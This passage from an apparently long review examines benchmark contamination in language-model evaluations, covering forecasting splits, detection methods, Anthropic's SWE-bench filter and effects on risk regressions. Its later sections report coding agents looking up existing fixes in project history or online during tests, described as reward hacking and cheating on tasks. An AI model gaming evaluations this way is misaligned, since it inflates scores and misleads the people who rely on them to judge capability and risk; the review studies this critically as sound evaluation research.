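The largest recent effects come from questions about whether an event will happen. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The main set had 208 questions settled between June 2024 and March 2026. Each model estimated a probability without searching the internet, and its answer counted as correct if the probability was on the right side of 50%.

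Eleven of the models had cutoffs late enough for some of the outcomes to be in their training data. All eleven were more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 0.05 to 0.26 (5 to 26 percentage points). These are five of them, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Model | Settled before cutoff | Settled after cutoff | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.8% (27) | 51.4% (181) | 26.4 |
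| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9% (156) | 44.2% (52) | 25.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 74.7% (91) | 54.5% (112) | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% (155) | 50.0% (50) | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63.0% (27) | 58.0% (181) | 5.0 |

Douven also assembled a clean set of 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, including 48 from the main set. To compare groups of models, Douven averaged each group's forecasts and calculated the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

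| Group | Main set | Clean set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 | +0.058 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 | −0.005 |

This is close to the two-model method, because the small models' training mostly ended before the questions were settled. The large models' forecasts were worse on the clean set while the small models' hardly changed, so harder questions probably don't explain the decline. The small models' error was 35.8% higher than the large models' on the main set, but only 8.9% higher on the clean set. However, the small models are a weak control because they were right on at most half of the main set, and harder questions may not lower the scores of models that are already guessing.

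The models' rankings also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.53 between the two sets. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Leaked outcomes probably explain part of the change, but 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably when many of them do little better than chance.

A second forecasting study, *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.4 on 120 questions without search. The model answered 69.2% correctly, but 52.7% when the study excluded questions that had opened before the model's cutoff. The percentages imply that 55 questions remained, so GPT-5.4 must have answered about 54 of the 65 excluded questions correctly, or 83%. GPT-4o, whose training ended in October 2023, scored 53.4% on 118 of the 120 questions. GPT-5.4's apparent lead over this much older model may therefore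 have come largely from knowing more recent news.

Some of that news didn't give away the outcome. Training data that runs until August includes how an election campaign stood in August, which is legitimate information for a forecast about September. When Chi and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search articles published before each forecast date, its accuracy on the clean questions rose from 52.7% to 67.3%. A time split on forecasting questions therefore measures the loss of both background information and leaked outcomes.

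### Items that a model can work out

Recall matters so much in forecasting because the answer is a short fact that nobody can work out with certainty in advance. After the event, many news articles may repeat the outcome in different words, so a model can learn it without seeing the question. But a capable model can often answer exam questions and programming problems using material that was available long before they appeared, and the solution to a particular item may exist in only a few places. If the answer is a long program, remembering its general idea may not be enough.

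Studies of such items have found no consistent drop after the cutoff, though each has weaknesses that could hide one.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions about 116 occupations, written from documents by regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. One question is about the concentration of anesthetic gas a veterinarian may allow during surgery. Fourteen of the models did at least as well on questions whose source appeared after the model's training cutoff as on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the newer questions and 59.6% on the older ones.

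A 17-point gain suggests that the newer questions were easier, which could conceal the effect of leaked answers. Question selection may also have contributed, because the researchers discarded any question that three smaller models all answered correctly. This would tend to remove questions whose answers were already widespread in training data. The researchers could not date 54% of the questions, and dated another 28% from assumptions about the website. A recent document may also restate an old rule, in which case the answer was available before the cutoff.

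**Research tasks.** Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, gave AI agents 30 research questions from published papers about language models. The agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions without seeing the paper. The score, called F₁, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of an agent's claims that match the published findings with the share of those findings it recovers. The researchers rated each task's difficulty, then compared papers from before and after two models' cutoffs (the number of tasks is in brackets):

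| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

When the three levels are weighted by their share of the 30 tasks, o4-mini averages 32.7 both before and after its cutoff. GPT-5's average falls from 41.4 to 34.7, but with so few tasks, a 7-point drop could easily be chance.

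Wang and colleagues argue that having read a paper is not enough to complete a task, because the agent must still write working code and interpret the results. This makes recall less useful, but it could still help, since they grade only the final conclusions. In one task, the agent must determine how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end. An agent that remembered this could report it regardless of what its own experiment found. The highest score on that task was 91.7, among the best in the study, though the researchers attribute such scores to the tasks' straightforward procedures.

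Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 interactive programming problems from contests for *InteractBench*. In these problems, a program has to ask for information as it runs. For example, it might need to find the third zero in a hidden list by asking for the sums of different stretches of the list. For each year, they calculated six models' average success on all problems from that year onwards. Success changed gradually, with no sudden drop that would suggest memorization up to a particular date.

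This makes a large effect less likely, but Li and colleagues did not split the problems at each model's training cutoff. Yearly averages can also hide a drop limited to the last few months of problems. The comparison did not adjust for difficulty either, so easier recent problems could have offset the loss of memorized solutions.

**Medical exams.** *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about exposure more than scores. The researchers showed six models original exam questions among altered copies and asked them to pick out the originals. A model that had trained on the 2015 and 2020 exams should recognize those questions more often than questions from 2026. But estimated contamination was not significantly lower for the 2026 exam than for the earlier ones. For Qwen3.5-35B, it was 8.6% to 9.5% for the 2015 questions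 and 9.6% to 10.5% for the 2026 questions. Since the researchers consider the 2026 exam too recent to have leaked, estimates of this size are probably false alarms.

A model can also recognize a question without knowing its answer. The researchers searched the web for questions from a 2023 exam for medical graduates and examined 194 of the pages they found. Of these, 169 contained the question or an equivalent one, but only 36 of those also gave the correct answer. Many of the others belonged to paid study sites that hide the answers from visitors. A model could therefore have trained on much of the exam without learning many of its answers.

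### The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad

A high score on fresh items is useful evidence even without an earlier score to compare it with. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a two-day contest in which high school students write full proofs for six problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that the best model it tested on the 2025 contest averaged less than 25%. The next contest took place on March 21 and 22, 2026, after the training cutoff of Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also lists scores of 95.2% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released the month before the contest.

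Leaked solutions to the olympiad problems cannot explain Mythos Preview's score. On an equally hard older contest, leaked answers could raise the model's score by at most 2.4 points. The result also shows that a saturated benchmark can greatly understate the difference between two models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are 3.2 points apart on GPQA Diamond but 55 points apart on the olympiad.

The main weakness is that there are only six problems. Mythos Preview attempted each one ten times, which reduces the effect of luck on individual attempts but does not make the problems more representative. If it had been unable to solve one more of the six, its score would have been up to 17 points lower.

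Grading is another concern, because AI models judged the proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof, then Gemini, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself graded it, and the lowest of the three grades counted. The two Anthropic judges might have favored Mythos Preview, but neither could raise a grade above Gemini's, and Gemini found no faults in 58 of the 60 proofs. The grading also does not seem to have been unusually lenient. Anthropic followed the grading method of MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, and its score for Opus 4.6 was 4.7 points below MathArena's.

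MathArena has since reported a similar result for GPT-5.5. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the model scored 98% on the same olympiad and 74% on a set of research-level questions. The olympiad score is equally strong evidence only if GPT-5.5's training also ended before the contest.

### Uncertain cutoffs and scarce new items

Developers do not always disclose a training cutoff, and researchers often disagree about it. For GPT-5.4, Douven uses September 2024, Krishnan and colleagues use June 2025, and Chi and colleagues use August 2025. If August 2025 is right, 129 of the 181 questions that Douven counted as post-cutoff had been settled before the model's training ended. Using a date that is too early puts possibly leaked items in the clean group, which makes the drop in scores look smaller. Using one that is too late can also make the drop look smaller, because it puts clean items in the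 exposed group.

The professional questions have the same problem. Krishnan and colleagues use a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, while Douven uses August 2025. If the later date is right, some of the documents that Krishnan and colleagues treated as new to Opus could have been in its training data. Douven found that moving every cutoff by a month in either direction did not change the main findings, but these disagreements are much larger than a month.

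Even when training cutoffs are known exactly, the newest models have the fewest items published after their cutoff. GPT-5.4 had only three such questions in ORQA. It attempted each three times and got seven of the nine attempts right, so its score of 77.8% is almost no evidence of whether its accuracy changed. More items appear over time, but by then newer models may have replaced the one being tested, and their training data may include those items.

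Finally, a recently published item may contain mostly old material, since contest problems can reuse familiar tricks and exam boards may reuse old questions.

New exams in the same format also preserve any advantage the format gives. Lasik and colleagues changed thousands of the medical questions, for example by replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" or by making the model select every true statement. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the originals and 47.0% on the altered versions. Some of the altered questions are harder, so inflation doesn't explain the whole 30-point drop. But comparing old and new exams would miss any part of the drop that comes from losing the help the answer options provide, because every year's exam offers that help.

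## Can memorized items be found and removed?

New items can show that a model's score is too high, but not which old items it had memorized. If researchers could identify those items, they could remove them and rescore the model on the rest, without writing a new test. The available methods find memorized items, but they also flag items that a model can't have seen and miss some that it has. Their error rates on the most capable models are mostly unknown.

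### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for text from the benchmark. A typical rule flags an item if a run of 13 words from it also appears in the training data.

The number of benchmark items found in training data depends on the length of the passage searched for. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for passages from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The search found a 15-word passage from 183 of the 346 problems long enough to contain one (53%), but a 25-word passage from only 77 of 219 (35%). Very short passages match stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which appears 6,519 times in the same data.

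The search also misses translations and paraphrases, such as the AIME questions that got past Anthropic's filter. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run the search.

### Completing a partial prompt

Outsiders can instead give a model the first part of a problem and check whether it reproduces the rest. Anand measured how often this test goes wrong, using seven open models from four families. Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words. One scoring rule required an exact match with the missing text, and the other required a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

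Anand used 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 to count false alarms. With 60% of the problem shown, exact matching produced no false alarms in 420 attempts, and ROUGE-L produced them in 2.1%. With 80% shown, the rates rose to 8.6% for exact matching and 13.1% for ROUGE-L. Three of the seven models may have seen the 2025 problems, but the 2026 problems are newer than all seven, and exact matching still flagged 6.2% of attempts on them.

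Most of these false alarms happen because the missing text is short and easy to guess. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains once 80% of the words are shown. Short endings also raised the flag rate on MATH-500. With 60% of the words shown, ROUGE-L flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left.

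Comparing models helps to remove guessable items. Anand counted a flag as specific to one model only if models from other families mostly failed to reproduce the text. This reduced the share of flagged MATH-500 problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 9.4% to 1.4% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5 therefore probably memorized part of the benchmark. However, if every family has memorized a widely copied item, this comparison will discard it as guessable.

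The completion test also misses contamination. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In earlier research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but the newer model completed only 2.6%. The newer model may have forgotten the problems, or it may still benefit from them without being able to recite them, and the test can't distinguish between these cases. Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and treating a negative result as weak evidence.

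### How reasoning training hides contamination

Other detectors, like the log-likelihood check on GSM8K, use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests ten detectors when researchers know which items a model has seen. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to half of the questions in six benchmarks and held out the other half. The best detector separated the two halves with an average AUC of 0.89, and several simpler ones reached about 0.73.

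The researchers then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and learns to favor the better ones. Although the new problems were clean, the detectors became less accurate, and longer training weakened them further. Much of the inflation remained:

| Model and stage | Average score, clean training | Average score, with test items | Inflation (points) |
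|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before GRPO | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 40.5% | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before GRPO | 33.3% | 40.7% | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after GRPO | 35.4% | 41.7% | 6.3 |

A simpler method, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, left the detectors about as accurate as before, so additional clean training doesn't explain their decline. Detection became harder when the researchers added GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far each update can change the model. Many reinforcement learning methods have a similar rule, so they may hide contamination too.

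Detection was harder still when the researchers gave a finished reasoning model a last round of training on test items with worked solutions. Scores rose sharply, but almost every detector did little better than chance. The model had become more confident about unseen questions of the same kind as well as the ones it had trained on. Some of the gain may therefore have been real improvement on that type of question, which a search for memorized items wouldn't find.

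### How many copies it takes to raise a score

Even a correctly identified item may have had little effect on the score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, the largest with 344 million parameters. The training data was web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems and their solutions. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*.

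Scores stayed close to those of clean models with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies. They fell to about zero when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, so the models had not learned to solve the problems. In Singh's experiment, by contrast, the models kept 99% of the gain after rewording. Singh used much larger models and single-value answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions.

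The models got better at predicting the test solutions much sooner than their scores improved. The researchers estimated how well a clean model could predict the solutions with unlimited computing power, and almost all the models that had seen even one copy did better. A detector that relies on text probabilities can therefore correctly flag a benchmark whose scores have barely changed.

Later training can weaken the effect of contamination. Contaminated models got worse at predicting the test solutions when trained for longer on fresh text, while clean models got better. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions.

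Scores also depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and higher temperatures add randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution, and longer solutions have more tokens to get wrong.

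The threshold of about 100 copies may not apply to leading models. In the study, 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, but they would make up about 0.0014% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a leading model might need fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had almost no mathematical ability beyond recall, so the study can't show how recall and ability combine in a model that already solves most of the test.

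### Anthropic's SWE-bench filter

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to remove memorized items from three versions of SWE-bench to find out whether recall explained why Claude Mythos Preview had scored so much higher than Claude Opus 4.6. Like OpenAI, it had seen signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, and it also found signs of memorization in SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro.

The filter works as follows:

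1. A Claude model acts as an auditor. It compares each patch a model wrote with the gold patch and gives a probability, from 0 to 1, that the model memorized the fix.
2. The auditor looks for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other solutions were possible. Its instructions tell it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
3. A separate rule flags patches that copy long stretches of the gold patch's comments.
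4. If any attempt by any model exceeds the chosen threshold, the filter removes that item for every model.
5. Anthropic rescores the models on the remaining items and repeats the process across the full range of thresholds.

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at every filter threshold, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 items remained. At Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization didn't explain the improvement.

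When Anthropic relaxed the filter and returned the flagged items, Mythos Preview's success rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. This suggests some recall, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some harder items that the older models couldn't solve. But the auditor looks for patches that resemble the gold patch, and such patches usually pass. The filter therefore tends to remove a model's successes, which could narrow Mythos Preview's lead even if it had memorized nothing.

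### Could recall produce the same graph?

*anthropic-error*, a short simulation posted on GitHub by kmdupr33, challenges Anthropic's conclusion. It creates 500 imaginary items, and Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of them. Mythos Preview solves the same items plus about half of the rest, and all of its extra successes come from memorization. The program raises the auditor's probability for each of these extra successes by 0.10 to 0.65, with the result capped at 0.9. The resulting graph looks much like Anthropic's, with a lead for Mythos Preview that hardly changes as the filter becomes stricter.

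However, the program filters each model using only that model's own probabilities. Anthropic removes an item for every model if any of them appears to have memorized it. Applying Anthropic's rule to the same imaginary items gives a very different result:

| Threshold | Average lead with separate filters (points) | Average lead with Anthropic's shared filter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no items removed) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
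| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce Anthropic's result. But the objection still matters, because the shared filter works in the simulation only if the auditor gives memorized items noticeably higher probabilities. If it gave them the same probabilities as other items, the lead would remain under either rule.

We can work out how poor the auditor would have to be. Suppose Mythos Preview solves everything Opus 4.6 solves, and that its whole lead L comes from memorized items. If the auditor catches a share r of those items and the filter removes a share R of the benchmark, then

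remaining lead = L(1 − r) / (1 − R)

Anthropic's figures give the remaining lead as at least L − 3.5 points, with R no higher than 15%. Solving for 1 − r gives the smallest share of memorized items that the auditor must have missed:

| Benchmark | Lead over Opus 4.6 (points) | Smallest lead after filtering (points) | Smallest share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 | 9.6 | 62% |
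| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.5 | 6.0 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 24.4 | 20.9 | 73% |

Recall could explain the whole lead only if the auditor missed most of the memorized items on all three benchmarks. That could happen if the model remembered how a fix works and wrote it in its own style. But Mythos Preview also improved on Anthropic's internal coding benchmarks, which are not in any training data, and this result doesn't depend on the auditor. Most of the lead is therefore probably real. Anthropic's discussion of memorization gives no scores for the internal benchmarks, however, so we can't tell from them whether recall added, say, one point or five to the lead on SWE-bench Verified.

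Testing the auditor on known cases would show how reliable it is. Anthropic could train two copies of a model, each on the gold patches for a different half of the items, and then give both the reinforcement learning that a released model receives. Running the auditor on the items that one copy solves only because it saw the patch would show how much recall from memory the auditor catches. Running it on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, where no patch can come from memory, would show how often it raises false alarms.

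Even a low false-alarm rate matters because the filter gives each item many chances to be flagged. If three models each make five attempts at an item, and the auditor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each attempt, the filter will remove about 14% of a clean benchmark. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for nearly all the items Anthropic's filter removed.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge that looks for leaked answers on web pages against human labels on one medical benchmark. The judge caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. An auditor that caught the same share of memorized patches would have cut a 13.1-point lead based purely on recall to about 2.6 points. But the medical test seems to have included only about 12 leaks, and finding an answer on a page is easier than deciding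 whether a programmer's solution came from memory.

### Memorized answers on BrowseComp

BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it with search tools. Anthropic believes some of the answers have leaked online and probably entered the training data, where the company has no easy way to identify them.

To estimate how many answers the model remembered, Anthropic ran it without tools or extended thinking, and it answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. In some responses, which were more than 5,000 tokens long, the model worked through the possibilities using what it already knew. Of the shorter responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

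The bound isn't strict. Some short correct answers may come from general knowledge, which would make 15.1% too high. But a model may also recall an answer only after a search result reminds it, and the questions with short responses may not be typical of the rest.

The effect on the score also depends on which answers the model remembers. If it remembers 15.1% of them and these are no easier or harder to find than the others, its score without recall would be

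(0.869 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) = 84.6%

This inflates the score by 2.3 points. If the model had failed every question whose answer it remembers, its score would be 71.8%. Even the 2.3-point correction matters when comparing models, because Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp by only 3.2 points. A fair comparison would require running the same test without tools on Opus 4.6.

Anthropic reported results for BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By September, its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 had no section on either.

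### Answers found during a test

Removing leaked answers from the training data doesn't stop a model with internet access from looking them up, as one did on SWE-Bench Pro. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many study sites have copied, the agent found both the question and its answer in 507 of 2,089 cases (24%). Among questions for which it found the answer but no separate page containing just the question, it got at least 97.5% right. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4% across the six sets.

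Coding agents with unrestricted access can also look for the fix in the project's stored history or online, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens. Jain did the work for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. In one task from a different version of SWE-bench, the agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the installed program was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

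Jain then deleted the projects' history and blocked all internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its successes had used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those items without looking up the answer, so counting every copied answer as inflation would greatly overstate the problem.

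Anthropic uses a stricter rule for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. It blocks websites known to discuss the exam and has Opus 4.6 review every transcript for retrieved answers. It marks confirmed cases wrong, even if the model could have answered unaided, which may make the score too low. The score could also be too high if the model finds answers on a site missing from the blocklist and the reviewer doesn't catch it.

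Blocking the web doesn't remove answers that a model has memorized. Endor Labs, a software security company, confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks. It attributed nearly all of these cases to fixes recalled from training, which prompt instructions could not prevent.

### Inflation differs between models

Removing contaminated items can change models' scores by very different amounts, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct for contamination. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and drew a logic test and some of their training data from the same collection. Of the 450 test items, 175 (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing these items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

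Most models in this comparison were versions of the same few systems with different additional training, so even closely related models can differ greatly in how much they gain from leaked items. Some of the variation may be noise, because only 275 items remained, but chance is unlikely to explain a 22-point change. The removed items may also have differed in difficulty.

Access to answers during a test can affect models just as unevenly. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain found that Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting scored 91.2% under the usual conditions and 82.0% with the history and web blocked. Opus 4.6 fell only from 76.3% to 76.1%, so the newer model's lead shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0. GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points at its highest setting. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions, since agents looked for existing fixes more often when Jain told them to keep working without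 stopping. Rerunning every model under the same restrictions corrects each score individually, whereas an average correction would adjust them all by the same amount.

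## What a false ceiling does to a capability-based risk estimate

When a risk regression uses the log-odds of success, memorized answers that add only two or three points to a score near 100% can double the predicted odds of harm. Log-odds rise steeply as the success rate approaches 100%, so a small change in the score becomes a large change in the regression's input.

### How memorization changes the log-odds

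Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of a benchmark's items without recalling any answers. The memorized share, m, is the fraction of the remaining items that it passes through memorization. Its observed score is then

observed score = p + m(1 − p)

and it fails only (1 − m)(1 − p) of the items. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so memorization raises the log-odds by

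ln[ (p + m(1 − p)) / (p(1 − m)) ]

As p approaches 1, the error in the log-odds approaches −ln(1 − m), while the inflation in percentage points, m(1 − p), approaches 0. With m = 50%, for example, a true score of 90% becomes 95%, and a true score of 95% becomes 97.5%. The inflation halves from 5 points to 2.5, but the error in the log-odds only falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

| Memorized share | Observed score if the true score is 90% | Error in log-odds | Error as the true score nears 100% |
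|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 92.5% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 97.5% | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.40 | 2.30 |

If the regression also puts risk on the log-odds scale, so that log-odds of harm = a + b × capability, an error e in capability multiplies the predicted odds of harm by exp(b × e). Near the ceiling, this factor is (1/(1 − m))^b, where m is the share of otherwise failed items that the model recalls. With b = 1, the predicted odds double if the model recalls half of those items and quadruple if it recalls three-quarters.

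Going back to raw percentages doesn't solve the problem, because real differences between models also shrink near the ceiling. When the true score is 95%, memorization adds 2.5 points, which is half of the improvement still possible.

### When the older models' scores are inflated

A new model's inflated score makes its risk estimate too high. Inflated scores among the older models, which determine the regression line, can make that estimate too low.

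An invented example shows why. Let capability be the log-odds of success on a benchmark, so that 0 is a score of 50% and 3 is about 95%. Let the true log-odds of harm, such as a successful attack by someone using the model, be −6 + capability. A researcher has accurate risk records for four models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose risks are 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%. A line fitted to their log-odds of harm against capability has a slope of 1. For a new model with a capability of 5, the line correctly predicts log-odds of −1, or a risk of 27%.

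Now suppose the two strongest of the four models recall about half of the answers they would otherwise miss. Their measured capabilities rise by 0.75, to 2.75 and 3.75, but their risk records stay the same. This lowers the slope to 0.76 and the predicted risk for the new model to 11%.

The table gives the predictions for other combinations, with every inflated score 0.75 too high. The true risk is 27% in each case.

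| Older models' scores | New model's score | Slope | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 1.00 | 27% |
| Top two inflated | Accurate | 0.76 | 11% |
| Top two inflated | Inflated | 0.76 | 17% |
| Accurate | Inflated | 1.00 | 44% |
| All inflated | Inflated | 1.00 | 27% |
| All inflated | Accurate | 1.00 | 15% |

Inflation varies between models, and this variation distorts the risk estimate. An equal error in every score, including the new model's, would cancel out.

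R², the usual check on a regression, does not reveal the problem. With the top two scores inflated, the line still accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the log-odds of harm. The error also grows as the researcher extrapolates further. For a model with a capability of 7, the flattened line predicts a risk of 35%, but the true risk is 73%.

Contamination can also steepen the slope. If the two weakest models' scores are 0.75 too high instead, the slope rises to 1.37 and the predicted risk for the new model to 44%. Even the same memorized share in every model steepens the line somewhat, because weaker models fail more items and so have more to gain. With m = 50% for all four, the error falls from 1.10 for the weakest model to 0.72 for the strongest, and the slope is 1.14. The line flattens only if the stronger models' log-odds rise more than the weaker models' do. Large models are better at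 exploiting leaked answers, so this is possible, but the evidence from SWE-bench Verified suggests that weaker models often gain more.

### When the benchmark runs out

True saturation steepens the slope. Suppose no model has memorized any benchmark answers, and the researcher adds a fifth model with a capability of 4 and a risk of 12%. The benchmark can't measure capabilities above 3, perhaps because faulty items cap every score at about 95%, so the two strongest models have the same measured capability even though one is more than twice as likely to cause harm. Risk seems to rise with little or no gain in capability, and the slope increases to 1.18.

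The effect on the prediction depends on how the researcher measures the new model. If a harder test correctly measures its capability as 5, the steeper line predicts a risk of 44%, which is too high. If the researcher uses the old benchmark, the new model gets a capability of 3 like the others, and the predicted risk is only 7%.

Contamination and saturation can occur together, and their effects can partly cancel. If memorization raises the model at 2 to 2.75 and the benchmark stops at 3, the slope for the five models is 1.06. The prediction for a correctly measured new model is 32%, fairly close to the truth. A plausible slope is therefore poor evidence that the scores behind it are accurate. A researcher who sees only that the top scores are close together also can't tell which way to correct the line.

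### When capability is only a control

Some studies control for capability, as Wang, Han and colleagues did when they checked whether safety benchmarks predicted success on customer-service tasks. Errors in measured capability make this kind of check less effective.

Suppose a safety score and a task-success rate each have a correlation of 0.60 with true capability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be 0.36, and it will disappear once the researcher controls for true capability. But suppose the researcher can control only for a contaminated measure, which has a correlation of 0.80 with true capability and errors unrelated to the other two scores. A correlation of 0.17 will then remain, and with enough models, the safety benchmark will falsely appear to predict success independently of capability.

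### Risk models based on expert judgement

The cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI are among the most detailed published attempts to convert benchmark scores into risk. They match each factor in an attack to the most relevant benchmark. Cybench generally represents factors that involve cryptography or creative tool use, and BountyBench represents those that involve exploiting flaws or the features of live systems. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The best AI models at the time scored up to 12.5% on it.

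The researchers chose benchmarks whose tasks they could rank by difficulty, so that the hardest task a model solves could represent its overall capability. They also asked an expert to rank some of the tasks and compared that ranking with their own. Using the hardest solved task is simple, but it makes the estimate very sensitive to memorization. For example, a model might be able to solve the 30 easiest of 40 tasks and have a 5% chance of recalling the solution to each of the other ten. Memorization would add an average of only 1.25 percentage points to its score. But if the ten chances are independent, the model would have a 40% chance of solving at least one task beyond its real ability, and a 23% chance of solving at least one of the five hardest.

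Contamination distorts the curve relating benchmark performance to risk less than it would distort a regression line, because the curve comes from experts' estimates, not from older models' inflated scores. It mainly affects the score of the model under assessment, usually causing an overestimate of risk, as in the 44% case above. Older models' inflated scores could still influence the experts indirectly. An expert who has watched a high-scoring model fail at real attacks may conclude that the benchmark tasks matter little, without realizing that the model had memorized their solutions.

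*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* proposes using its experts' estimates to convert future models' Cybench scores into indicative probabilities. The probabilities for new models need the most caution, because published solutions have had more time to enter those models' training data. New models are also the most likely to reach the end of the curve, where the method can underestimate risk.

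### A capability index with leaked questions

A capability index can reduce the damage from one contaminated benchmark by averaging it with others, and how much depends on that benchmark's weight. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) compares it with 16 other models on a Capability Index with five equally weighted parts: programming, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an average of English benchmarks and an average of German ones. The index divides each score by the best score of any model in the comparison, then averages the results.

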